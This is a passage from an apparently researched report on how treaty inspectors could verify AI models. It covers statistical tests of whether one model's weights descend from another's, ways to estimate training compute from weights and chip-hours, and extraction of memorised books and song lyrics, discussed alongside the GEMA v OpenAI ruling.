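*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford paper from February 2025, five months before the dispute, presents a test that addresses the problem of the unknown false positive rate. Its null hypothesis, meaning the assumption being tested, is that the two models' weights are statistically independent. This holds if training started from separate random weights, even if both developers used the same data, code and design.

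The test relies on a symmetry in the networks. Each layer of a language model contains a block that expands the token's vector into a longer list of intermediate values, called hidden units, and then shrinks it again. Each block in Meta's Llama-2-7B has 11,008 hidden units. Every hidden unit has one set of incoming weights and one set of outgoing weights. If someone moves unit 5 to position 900 along with both sets of weights, the model still computes exactly the same thing.

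The order of the units is therefore an accident of the random starting weights. The developer was just as likely to draw the same weights in any other order, and because standard training methods treat all positions alike, training would then have produced the same model with its units in that order. So an unrelated suspect model should be no closer to the developer's actual model than to any reordered copy of it.

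A toy case shows how this gives a probability. Suppose that each model has one layer with eight hidden units and a single weight per unit:

A = (0.70, −0.50, 0.10, −0.70, 0.50, −0.10, 0.30, −0.30)
B = (0.75, −0.45, 0.05, −0.75, 0.45, −0.05, 0.35, −0.35)

Each weight in B differs from its counterpart in A by 0.05, so the squared differences add up to 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. Across all 40,320 possible orders of A's weights, the sum averages 3.46, and only the original order gives a sum as low as 0.02.

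An inspector needs to try only a sample of them. Suppose she makes 99 shuffled copies of A and measures how far each copy, and the original, is from B. If the models are unrelated, the original is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking of these 100 distances, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of being the closest. If it is the closest, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are unrelated) is 0.01. If 25 copies were closer than the original, the p-value would be 0.26, which is no evidence of copying.

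The p-value is exact because it comes from counting. Section 1's example needed about 3,000 innocent models to demonstrate a false positive rate of one in a thousand. Here the inspector makes her own controls by shuffling one of the two models, and 999 shuffled copies would be enough for a p-value of 0.001. The assumptions about training apply only to the model she shuffles, so a government could shuffle its own model and compare it with a rival's file without trusting anything the rival said about how it trained its model.

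The assumptions would fail for a training method that gave each hidden unit a different learning rate according to its position, because this would break the symmetry. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, would also break it if the analysis treated the choice of units as fixed, but Zhu and colleagues extend their proof to cover dropout.

A test that uses n shuffled copies can't give a p-value below 1/(n + 1), so Zhu and colleagues also built a faster version. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the best overall match. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is a random shuffle. If one descends from the other, each unit mostly pairs with the unit in the same position. A standard formula converts the agreement with the original order into a p-value for each layer. Because each layer's units can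 be shuffled separately, these p-values are independent, and another formula combines them.

### What the test found

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the same architecture as Llama-2-7B, which make 210 pairs. It identified all 69 pairs that were related according to documentation. With 99 shuffled copies, comparing Llama-2-7B with its listed descendants gave the minimum possible p-value of 0.01, while comparing it with four unrelated models gave 0.26, 0.63, 0.75 and 0.98. For the related pairs, the faster version of the test gave p-values below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of the computer's number format.

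One of the descendants was Llemma, a mathematics model. Its developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Meta had used originally. The test still found very strong evidence of the link. It also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama-2-70B, again with a p-value too small for the computer to represent. Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same architecture but a different origin, gave a p-value of 0.57.

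Comparing the models' answers would have been a worse test of common origin. Code Llama is descended from Llama 2, yet its next-token predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did.

Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture and dataset, changing only the random initial weights and the order of the data. At four points during training, up to 18 billion tokens, the p-values were scattered widely, as expected for unrelated models. This is the most relevant result for the Huawei dispute because it shows that the test, unlike a correlation of spreads, does not flag models as related merely because they share an architecture and training data.

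Inspectors would still have to allow for the number of comparisons. If they check one sealed file against 100 possible ancestors and act on any p-value of 0.01 or less, they should expect about one false match. A threshold of one in a million would remove the problem and miss almost no real descendants, because their p-values are so small.

### Disguised copies

Someone who copied a model and knows how the test works can defeat the first version by shuffling the hidden units. Renumbering a model's channels would similarly defeat the centred correlation in the Solar Open case.

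The second version of the test allows for this. In Llama-style models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called gate and up, and the model multiplies their results. A copier who moves a unit has to move both sets of weights. The inspector feeds the same text through the two models, pairs up their units by the gate values, and then pairs them again by the up values. If one model is a shuffled copy of the other, both pairings show the same shuffle. If the models are unrelated, the pairings should agree no more often than by chance.

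Because this version of the test drops the assumptions about training, there is no longer a proof that its output is a true p-value. Zhu and colleagues checked it on the 141 unrelated pairs, and the values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should. Related pairs again gave values too small for the computer to represent. But 141 pairs without a false alarm can only support a limit of around 2% on the false positive rate, and the pairs overlap, so an inspector shouldn't read 10⁻³⁰⁸ from this version as a literal probability.

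The test was hard to evade in the attacks the researchers tried. They replaced the blocks of Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama 2, one at a time with new ones twice as wide, trained from random weights to imitate the originals. The test still found the connection in each replaced block, presumably because a new block has to take in and produce the same signals as the old one. It also works across different architectures and on single components. For example, it identified which layers of Llama-3.1-8B Meta had kept when cutting the model down to make Llama-3.2-3B. Inspectors could use it to look for a borrowed component, like Naver's encoder, or for an upcycled model.

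To detect a different disguise, Zhang and Goldstein take the rows for tokens that both models' vocabularies share and calculate the rotation that best maps one model's rows onto the other's. This rotation should be random if the models were trained independently, and close to no rotation or a plain reordering if they are related by descent. The p-value includes a penalty for searching every possible reordering. The method classified every pair in LeaFBench correctly, but its theory assumes an idealised training procedure that AdamW, the most common one in practice, doesn't quite match.

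### Signatures of descent in 2026

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, found a way to make shuffling irrelevant. They multiply the block's outgoing matrix by its incoming one:

M = W_out W_in

Shuffling the hidden units rearranges the columns of the first matrix and the rows of the second in the same way, so their product doesn't change. Scaling a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor also leaves the product unchanged.

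M is not yet a fingerprint, because training pushes the diagonal of this matrix in a similar direction in every model. So Thakur and Khoury subtract the average of the diagonal, which for a matrix of width d leaves

R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries and I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. They then take the cosine similarity between the two models' R matrices and average it over the layers. In their tests on small models, this centring cut the spurious similarity between unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

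In comparisons with Llama-2-7B, Meta's chat version scored 0.995, Vicuna scored 0.996, and Code Llama, which had been trained much further, scored 0.336. The highest score among seven unrelated models with the same architecture was 0.0004. Code Llama's score is more than 800 times that, but the formal guarantee is weak because ranking a model against seven controls can't give a p-value below 1/8. The rest of the case depends on the size of the gap, which is persuasive but doesn't come with an error rate.

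A determined copier can also try to evade these tests. In small test networks, an attack that pushed the score down to the detection threshold reduced performance by only 1.5%, while pushing it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%. Thakur and Khoury argue that rotating the vectors that pass between layers would hide a copy but would also break a Llama-style model, because of its normalisation weights. A copier can avoid that damage by multiplying those weights into the matrices that follow and setting them all to 1 before rotating. Zhang and Goldstein's method treats this kind of rotation as a possible disguise. Inspectors would do well to run several tests that fail in different ways.

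Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, propose a more compact signature. They reduce each of a model's matrices to one number describing how its largest eigenvalues (a measure of how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions) tail off. A model with 32 layers becomes a table of 224 numbers, which fine-tuning barely changes. They assembled up to 499 models to test it on. Like the accusers' measure in the Huawei case, it is a similarity score without exact error rates, so it is better suited to listing possible ancestors than to proving descent.

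### Distillation, missing ancestors and lawful copies

None of these tests of weights will detect distillation into a fresh model. Zhu and colleagues classify a model as independent if it was trained from its own random start, even if it learned from another model's outputs. Thakur and Khoury found that distilled students scored 0.002 on average against their teachers, compared with 0.003 for unrelated models. A state could transfer much of a rival's capability this way. If a treaty prohibits this, inspectors will need the training data or records of the queries to detect it.

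Tests based on outputs are only a limited remedy. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares models only by their answers. On benchmarks covering more than 600 models, the test identified 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derived. But its targets were fine-tuned and otherwise adapted models, and one wrong accusation in every ten or twenty is far too many for a treaty.

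As in the Naver case, the inspector also needs the suspected ancestor's weights. A laboratory with an unreleased model may be reluctant to hand them over, though escrow could make this acceptable if the third party held both models' weights and released only the result. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes alternative tests that use the ancestor's training data and the order in which the developer used it, and need only text or predictions from the suspect model. Developers may be just as reluctant to disclose their training data and its order, so the paper suggests revealing only part of this information, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles.

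A match alone can't establish who copied whom, because the same tiny p-value appears if B came from A, if A came from B, or if both came from a third model. An accuser could fine-tune the accused party's leaked weights and present the result as the original. Dated hash commitments from both sides can rule this out by establishing a date by which each model existed.

Common origin is not in itself a breach either. Vicuna and Code Llama both descend from Llama 2, whose weights Meta published for others to build on. Thakur and Khoury call their output "a similarity score, not a legal determination". The p-value also doesn't show how much further training a party has done. Vicuna, a light fine-tune, and Llemma, which was trained on 750 billion extra tokens, both had p-values too small for the computer to represent.

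## Training compute: checking a declared training run

Whether a party has broken a compute limit depends on how much training it has done, which the tests of common origin could not measure. A simple formula gives a language model's training compute from its parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on, but only the parameter count can be read from the weights file.

Solar Open 2, the successor to the model in Ko's mistaken accusation, is a good test case because Upstage has published its weights and training figures, and the figures fall very close to the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty. No treaty limits the model, and nobody has accused Upstage of understating anything.

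### Six operations per weight per token

A language model spends most of its effort multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the products. That makes two operations per weight for each token the model reads. During training, the program then works backwards through the layers to find out how to adjust each weight, which takes about four more. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, therefore estimated training compute as

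C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in training. In a mixture-of-experts model, N covers only the active experts. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to a research group's database of AI models, follows the same convention.

The model card for Upstage's *Solar Open 2* lists 250 billion weights, of which about 15 billion are active for any one token, and about 12 trillion pretraining tokens. This gives

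C ≈ 6 × (15 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A treaty that counted all 250 billion weights would put the same run at 1.8 × 10²⁵, about 17 times as much.

Solar Open 2 is 8% over MIRI's limit when only active weights are counted, a margin small enough that whether it complies depends on how embedding tables are treated. Kaplan and colleagues left these tables out of N. Solar Open 2 has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens and represents each with 4,096 numbers, so one table holds 805 million weights. If the 15 billion active weights include both an input and an output table, leaving out both lowers the total to 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is under the limit. Leaving out only the input table, which is used for lookup rather than multiplication, gives 1.02 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still over the limit.

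The formula also ignores a part of attention whose compute grows with the length of text the model processes at once. Leaving it out was reasonable for Kaplan and colleagues, whose texts were 1,024 tokens long, but Solar Open 2 can process a million tokens at once. Only 12 of its 48 layers use attention whose compute grows this way, but at full length those 12 could use more compute than the rest of the model. Developers usually keep very long texts for a late stage of training, so the omitted compute may be small, but the model card does not give the share of training tokens that came from such texts.

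Epoch AI gives even its most confident estimates a 90% range of a factor of three in either direction. For Solar Open 2, that range would run from 3.6 × 10²³ to 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A treaty could narrow the range by specifying exactly what to count, but it would have to do so before anyone trained a model near the limit.

It would also need a rule for inherited weights. Upstage copied 2.3% of Solar Open 2's weights from the model's predecessor and set the rest to random numbers. According to Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the earlier model was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 12 billion active weights. Epoch AI includes the compute of any pretrained model that a developer uses as a component, which would bring the total to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If inspectors treated Solar Open 2 as further training of an existing model, MIRI's lower limit of 10²³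 FLOP would apply, and the run would be eleven times that limit instead of 8% over the higher one.

### The number that is not in the file

An inspector can confirm N, the number of parameters the model uses for each token. She takes the total parameter count from the file, which is 250,287,794,944 for Solar Open 2, and subtracts the parameters of the experts that a token doesn't use. Solar Open 2 uses nine of its 321 experts for each token. The number nine is a software setting, so she can't confirm it from the weight matrices alone, but she can run the model with other settings and see whether it performs worse.

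The file does not record D, the number of training tokens, as it does the parameter count. Training this design takes 6 × 15 billion = 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so it reaches MIRI's limit at 11.1 trillion tokens. Upstage declared 12 trillion, which is over the limit. If another developer trained the same design on 12 trillion tokens but declared 11 trillion, an inspector could not detect the false declaration from the shape or size of the matrices.

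### Two million chip-hours

Upstage also reports using 2 million chip-hours on Nvidia B200s, which gives a second way to check the total. Two million hours is 7.2 × 10⁹ seconds. Dividing 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP by that gives 1.5 × 10¹⁴, or 150 trillion, operations per second for each chip.

A B200's advertised peak is about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the declared run would have used less than 7% of it. Epoch AI finds that large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of peak. The table shows how much computation the declared chip-hours would allow, and how many tokens the model could have been trained on with that computation.

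| Share of peak speed | Total compute (FLOP) | Tokens at 15 billion active weights |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% (implied by the declared tokens) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 12 trillion |
| 30% | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 54 trillion |
| 40% | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 72 trillion |
| 50% | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | 90 trillion |
| 100% | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 180 trillion |

At 40% of peak, the chips could have done six times as much computation as the declared tokens required. This gap has many possible innocent explanations. The model card gives tokens for pretraining only and doesn't specify which stages the hours cover. They may include later training, trial runs, failed runs and the production of synthetic text. Chips also spend time waiting for data, and training a model with hundreds of experts requires moving a lot of data between them. Engineers using a new design on new hardware may not have had time to make it run fast. Some of the hours could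 also be time that Upstage reserved and didn't use.

Under a treaty, a gap like this would justify asking for a breakdown of the hours, but it would not be evidence of a hidden run, since ordinary development could easily account for all of it.

The calculation must specify which peak speed it uses, because chipmakers quote roughly double the speed for 8-bit arithmetic and double again for matrices with a convenient pattern of zeros. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers did not report the precision they used, leaving its compute uncertain by a factor of four. This is one reason Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can. But counting operations means trusting the declared D. The chip-hours are also declared, and inspectors would have to check them against hardware records.

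### Inferring tokens from the loss

More training makes a model better at predicting text, so an inspector might try to work backwards from how well it predicts. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted a formula for the loss while developing a model called Chinchilla:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 represents the part of the text that no model could predict. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Doubling the tokens would double the compute and lower the loss to 1.91, a drop of 0.03, or about 1.5%. An inspector whose expected loss was wrong by 0.03 would therefore be wrong about the compute by a factor of two.

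Inferring D from the loss gets harder as training runs get longer. At 12 trillion tokens, doubling D lowers the loss by only 0.016. Going from 12 trillion to 72 trillion, the sixfold difference in the table above, lowers it by 0.035. The difference between MIRI's limit of 11.1 trillion and Upstage's declared 12 trillion changes the loss by only about 0.002. The DeepMind researchers fitted the formula to conventional models, not mixtures of experts, so these figures are only a guide, but even a better formula would have to be extremely precise to distinguish 11.1 trillion tokens from 12 trillion.

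It is hard to know what loss the declared run should have reached, though anyone with the weights can measure the model's actual loss on a fixed text to several decimal places. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and the tokenizer. The constants also depend on the text used for the measurement and the quality of the training data. A developer who filtered out more low-quality text could reach a lower loss with the same number of tokens, which would look like extra compute to the inspector.

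### Inferring compute from test scores

Test scores let inspectors compare models with different tokenizers. When a developer publishes almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the model's compute from its test scores. It collects models whose compute and scores are known, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each test, and reads off the compute that matches the new model's scores. Using many tests and comparing only models of similar efficiency improves the estimate.

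An inspector who judged training compute by benchmark scores would have put Upstage's two models in the wrong order. By the 6ND estimate, Solar Open 2 took about a quarter less compute than its predecessor. Yet it scored 95.7% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, against 87.7% for the older model. On SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs to fix, it scored 70.4% against 15.4%. Part of the reason may be the newer design. According to a comment on the model's page, *Question on the architecture ablation and 1M-context evaluation*, Upstage's technical report shows that this design reaches a given level of ability with fewer tokens.

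*Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026), from the Italian-led company Paradigma, describes a more extreme case, a model with one billion weights that scored 94% on AIME 2026. Its reported training compute was 1.71 × 10²¹ FLOP. Solar Open 2 used more than 600 times as much and scored less than two points higher. Both compute totals leave out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes.

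Limite achieved its high math score partly through distillation. After pretraining, it solved about 3% of the AIME problems when it answered without reasoning first. After training on millions of worked solutions, it could reason at length and solved 82%. The compute total includes the training on those solutions but not the compute used to produce them. Limite is also a specialist. When asked to explain photosynthesis in simple terms, it began describing how cells divide. Inspectors who tested it on a wide range of subjects would soon notice such gaps, so a broad set of tests is much better evidence than any single score.

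Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a broad measure by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Among models that share a recipe, ability on this scale rises with the logarithm of compute. The slope varied a good deal, though, even between successive generations of Meta's Llama. Half a point on the scale corresponds to 12 times as much compute at the Llama 2 slope and 64 times as much at the Llama 3.1 slope. (GPT-5 was about half a point above GPT-4.5.)

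The slope also affects estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell about sixfold a year, with estimates ranging from no fall to a factor of 50. If an inspector's comparisons were two years out of date, the resulting estimate would be off by a factor of 36 at that rate, compared with nine at the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues cite. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from this calculation because distillation and synthetic data add compute that isn't counted in the totals. An inspector can't do the same without knowing which models are distilled.

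Estimates in Epoch AI's middle confidence category have a 90% range of a factor of ten either way. If that range is accurate, inspectors would need an estimate of at least 10²⁵ FLOP to be 95% sure that a training run had exceeded MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Looking for a clock in the weights

Training changes a model's weights, so the weights may contain some record of how long training lasted. They do in small networks, but nobody appears to have published a validated method for estimating the number of training tokens from a large language model's weights.

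The idea goes back at least to *Classifying the classifier* (2020), in which Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues trained 16,000 small image-recognition networks with randomly chosen settings, then trained other networks to guess the settings from the finished weights. The image-recognition networks had at most about 390,000 weights each. The guesses were fairly accurate for the dataset, the training algorithm and the method of setting the initial weights, but not for the batch size, the number of examples the network processes between adjustments. Often 5,000 consecutive weights were enough to do much better than chance.

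*Hyper-Representations* (Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth, 2021) tried to predict directly how many passes through the data a network had been trained for. For toy networks of 100 weights that differed only in their random starting weights, the predictions explained 97% of the variation in training length. This fell to 17% when the learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the weights) and other settings also varied. For image networks with about 5,000 weights and varied settings, the figure was around 50%.

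The drop from 97% to 17% shows that a method can do very well on models trained in the same way and then fail on one whose training recipe is unknown. To calibrate a method for Solar Open 2, inspectors would want many models of similar size, each with a known history. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of about 2,500 models made for this kind of research. The collection includes 264 small language models, but its largest model of any kind has 900 million weights, less than 1/250 of Solar Open 2's total.

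Calibration is easier for fine-tuning when inspectors have the starting model, because they can make their own examples. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 2,000 copies of the image generator Stable Diffusion on sets of 1 to 1,000 pictures. From the changes to the weights, they could tell with 92% accuracy which of five set sizes in that range a new copy had trained on. Smaller sets left larger changes, apparently because the model overfits to a few pictures more quickly, so a larger change doesn't necessarily mean more training data. Compute also depends on how many times the model went through the pictures, not just on how many there were.

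The most promising signal for language models came from the rise in loss when developers compress a model by rounding its weights. Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, measured the damage on more than 1,500 compressed checkpoints of models with up to 12 billion weights. They found that it grew with training:

damage ≈ 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50)

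Here P is the number of bits per weight. They suggested that the model tolerates small errors early in training because its weights are still moving a lot, but later depends on fine differences between them. They proposed using the damage to measure how thoroughly a model had been trained. By this formula, doubling the tokens increases the damage by 44%, a far stronger signal than a 1.5% drop in the loss.

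Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argued in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that the earlier work had mistaken the effect of the learning rate for the effect of the number of training tokens. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, so the checkpoints with more tokens also tended to have a lower rate. To separate the two effects, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a small model at a constant rate up to 100 billion tokens and branched off shorter runs along the way, lowering the rate at the end of each. Quantization damaged the finished models by about the same amount, although some had trained on nearly ten times as many tokens as others.

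SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, showed the same pattern at full scale. The damage rose at the start, stayed fairly level through trillions of tokens at a constant learning rate, and then rose sharply as the learning rate came down. Averaging several checkpoints and training on longer texts each reduced it again, so a developer could lower this measure of training length by accident.

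The overall size of the weights is no better. *Data Predictability Shapes Weibull Weight-Scale Growth in Transformer Training* (2026) presents a law for predicting how much the weights grow, based on how predictable the training text is from one token to the next. Its predictions were off by about 6% on versions of a familiar text corrupted to different degrees, but the law failed for computer code. If growth depends on the text in this way, an inspector who doesn't know the training data can't convert growth into a number of tokens.

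### Compute that leaves no total

Even a perfect estimate of training length from the final weights would cover only the path that led to them, and a developer may use a lot of compute elsewhere, such as on trial runs. Prignano and colleagues chose many of Limite's settings with shorter experimental runs, whose weights they had no reason to keep. At one point they also trained three copies of the model in parallel on about 6 billion tokens each and averaged the results into one. That stage used three times as much compute as training a single copy, but the averaged file has the same size and shape as any one of the three.

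Generating synthetic data can take far more compute. Upstage generated 4.5 trillion tokens of text for the first Solar Open. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, since there is no backward step. If, for illustration, the generating model had 100 billion active weights, the text would have taken 9 × 10²³ FLOP, more than half as much as training Solar Open on all 20 trillion tokens. Any text that the developer generated and discarded would add to this. Whether this compute counts towards a limit depends on the treaty, but it can't be calculated from the finished model's weights, because they don't show which model generated the text or how large that model was.

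Reinforcement learning hides compute in a similar way. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Prignano and colleagues show that the wrong attempts then contribute nothing to the change in the weights, which points in the same direction as ordinary training on the correct answers alone.

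Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds and all are equally long. Generating the ten attempts takes 10 × 2N = 20N operations per token of length, and training on the one success takes another 6N. Applied to the tokens the model learned from, the 6ND rule would count only 6N of the 26N operations, or 23%. More elaborate versions also learn from the failures, so the proportion varies, but the final weights don't record the number of attempts. Chip-hours would include all of this compute, which may partly explain why Upstage's are so high.

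### When a lower bound is possible

The weights are more useful for detecting a gross understatement. Suppose a party declares a run of 10²² FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft starts to require reports, but its model matches models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP on dozens of unrelated tests. Better algorithms could explain this hundredfold difference only if the developer were about two and a half years ahead of everyone else, assuming the sixfold annual improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate. If inspectors allowed for a generous two-year lead, they would divide 10²⁴ by 36 and still get about 3 × 10²² FLOP, three times the declared amount.

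This argument needs a broad set of tests, because if inspectors used AIME alone, Limite would lower the bound to about 10²¹. It also fails if the model was distilled from another. A distilled model can have abilities that came from somebody else's compute, so the bound applies to the student and teacher together. Inspectors would have to rule out distillation before attributing the shortfall to a hidden run.

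Inspectors could make a better estimate for a declared run if they already had its code and data, as MIRI's draft would provide. They could train small versions with the same recipe and measure how the loss falls, instead of relying on a formula fitted to other models. Checkpoints from the first weeks would also help, because Kaplan and colleagues found that the early part of a training curve roughly predicts the rest. If the finished model had a much lower loss than the declared number of tokens could explain, inspectors would know that something else had gone into the weights, perhaps more tokens, better data or a teacher model, but they couldn't tell which from the loss alone.

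## Training data: recovered texts and estimated mixtures

Inspectors checking a rule on training data might want to know whether a developer used a particular text, such as a stolen document or a laboratory protocol for making a dangerous virus. They might also want to know the overall makeup of the data, such as how much of it was biology. Inspectors can sometimes find very convincing evidence in the weights that a particular text was used, but they can learn much less about the data as a whole.

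### Books recovered from open weights

Large models memorise some of the text they train on, and anyone with the weights can measure how much. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and other developers used for training. They selected half at random and chose the rest by hand, including popular novels and works by authors suing Meta.

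They take a passage of 100 tokens, feed the first 50 to the model, and calculate the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of 50 separate probabilities:

p = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

The model produces all 50 numbers in one pass, so nobody has to generate text repeatedly until it matches. Their product, p, is normally tiny. A model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce the whole continuation only 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues count a continuation as recovered if p is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They then move ten characters along and repeat the test until the end of the book, which means testing about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one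 recovered continuation.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a coverage of about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. For 43% of the book, the model would produce the right continuation at least half the time. Cooper and colleagues then tried to extract the whole novel in one run. They gave the model the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, adding a chapter heading whenever it would have stopped. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, and the copy scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

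### What long recall proves

A match this long is very unlikely to be luck. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) roughly estimates the false positive rate of such a test as the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Suppose there are only two equally plausible choices for each of 50 tokens. That makes 2⁵⁰ continuations, or about 10¹⁵, so a tester who tried a thousand prompts would have about a one in a trillion chance of matching the text by accident. The formula assumes that all the continuations are about equally likely, so it would be wrong for legal boilerplate or for a prompt that already contains the answer.

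Cooper and colleagues also checked for false alarms by running their procedure on four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. They tested about 62,000 passages from one of these, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage reached even a trillionth of the 0.1% threshold.

Another check used Phi-4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. Phi-4 reproduced four short passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were well-known quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Phi-4 had very probably memorised them, but from other sources. An inspector who tested only those four passages would have wrongly concluded that Microsoft had trained the model on Coates's book.

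A model that recites an entire novel must have learned from something close to a full copy, because scattered quotations can't add up to the whole book. The recitation doesn't show which copy was used, since a licensed e-book, a pirated file and a web page with the same words would all leave the same trace. This doesn't matter if a treaty bans the text itself, such as the virus protocol. If it bans a source, such as a database stolen from another government, inspectors would need to find something that appears only in that source, perhaps a misprint.

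### GEMA v OpenAI

Munich's Regional Court I (LG München I) has already decided a case on recall of this kind. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, decided on 11 November 2025, the court largely upheld a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. The case concerned the lyrics of nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken".

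GEMA's lawyers had asked chatbots running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o for the words of each song, and then for its chorus and verses. Without searching the web, the chatbots returned the lyrics with some changes. OpenAI objected that the lawyers had provoked these answers by trying their prompts repeatedly and telling some of the chatbots to act as experts on song lyrics. The court held that it could establish memorisation by comparing the original lyrics with the answer to a simple prompt. GEMA did not have to point to a particular block of data in the weights.

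Treaty inspectors would like a standard of proof this easy to meet, but the court never had to decide whether the lyrics were in OpenAI's training data, the kind of question that would matter most to inspectors. The judgment records as a fact that they were, and Klos (2025), in *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT*, reports that this was undisputed. The parties argued about whether the models contained the lyrics, whereas a government accused of using forbidden data would deny having used it.

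Short matches are also weaker evidence. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a critique of the ruling, questions whether small fragments such as a 25-word chorus can show that a model is a copy of a work. A famous chorus appears on many websites, and the court noted that models tend to reproduce text that occurred many times in their training data. Inspectors therefore could not tell from the recited lyrics alone which of those websites OpenAI had used.

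*GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a summary of the case, lists it as pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court. The lower court has since applied similar reasoning to music, ruling against the song generator Suno on 31 July (LG München I, 2026). *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards part of the original, and that this contradicted a British court's ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty.

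### When nothing comes out

Inspectors learn very little from failing to recover a text. The table shows how much of two novels Cooper and colleagues could recover from three models, counting only continuations with a probability of at least 1%. Developers had trained all three models on Books3, which contains both novels.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
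| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Meta used *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued the company, but the recovery test found almost none of its text. This is typical, since coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books, even in the large Llama models. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*, but its recovery rate across randomly chosen passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%.

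Models can store only a small fraction of their training text. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* cites an estimate that language models store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, the 250 billion weights of Solar Open 2, the Upstage model from the previous section, could hold about 110 gigabytes. Its 12 trillion training tokens, at four bytes each, would be about 48 terabytes of text. Even if that text were compressed to an eighth of its size, the weights could hold less than 2% of it.

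Suppose that recovery fails for 80% of the books a model trained on and for all the books it didn't train on. A failure is then only 1.25 times as likely if the accused party is innocent as if it is guilty. An inspector who started with a 50% estimate of guilt would lower it to 44% after one failure.

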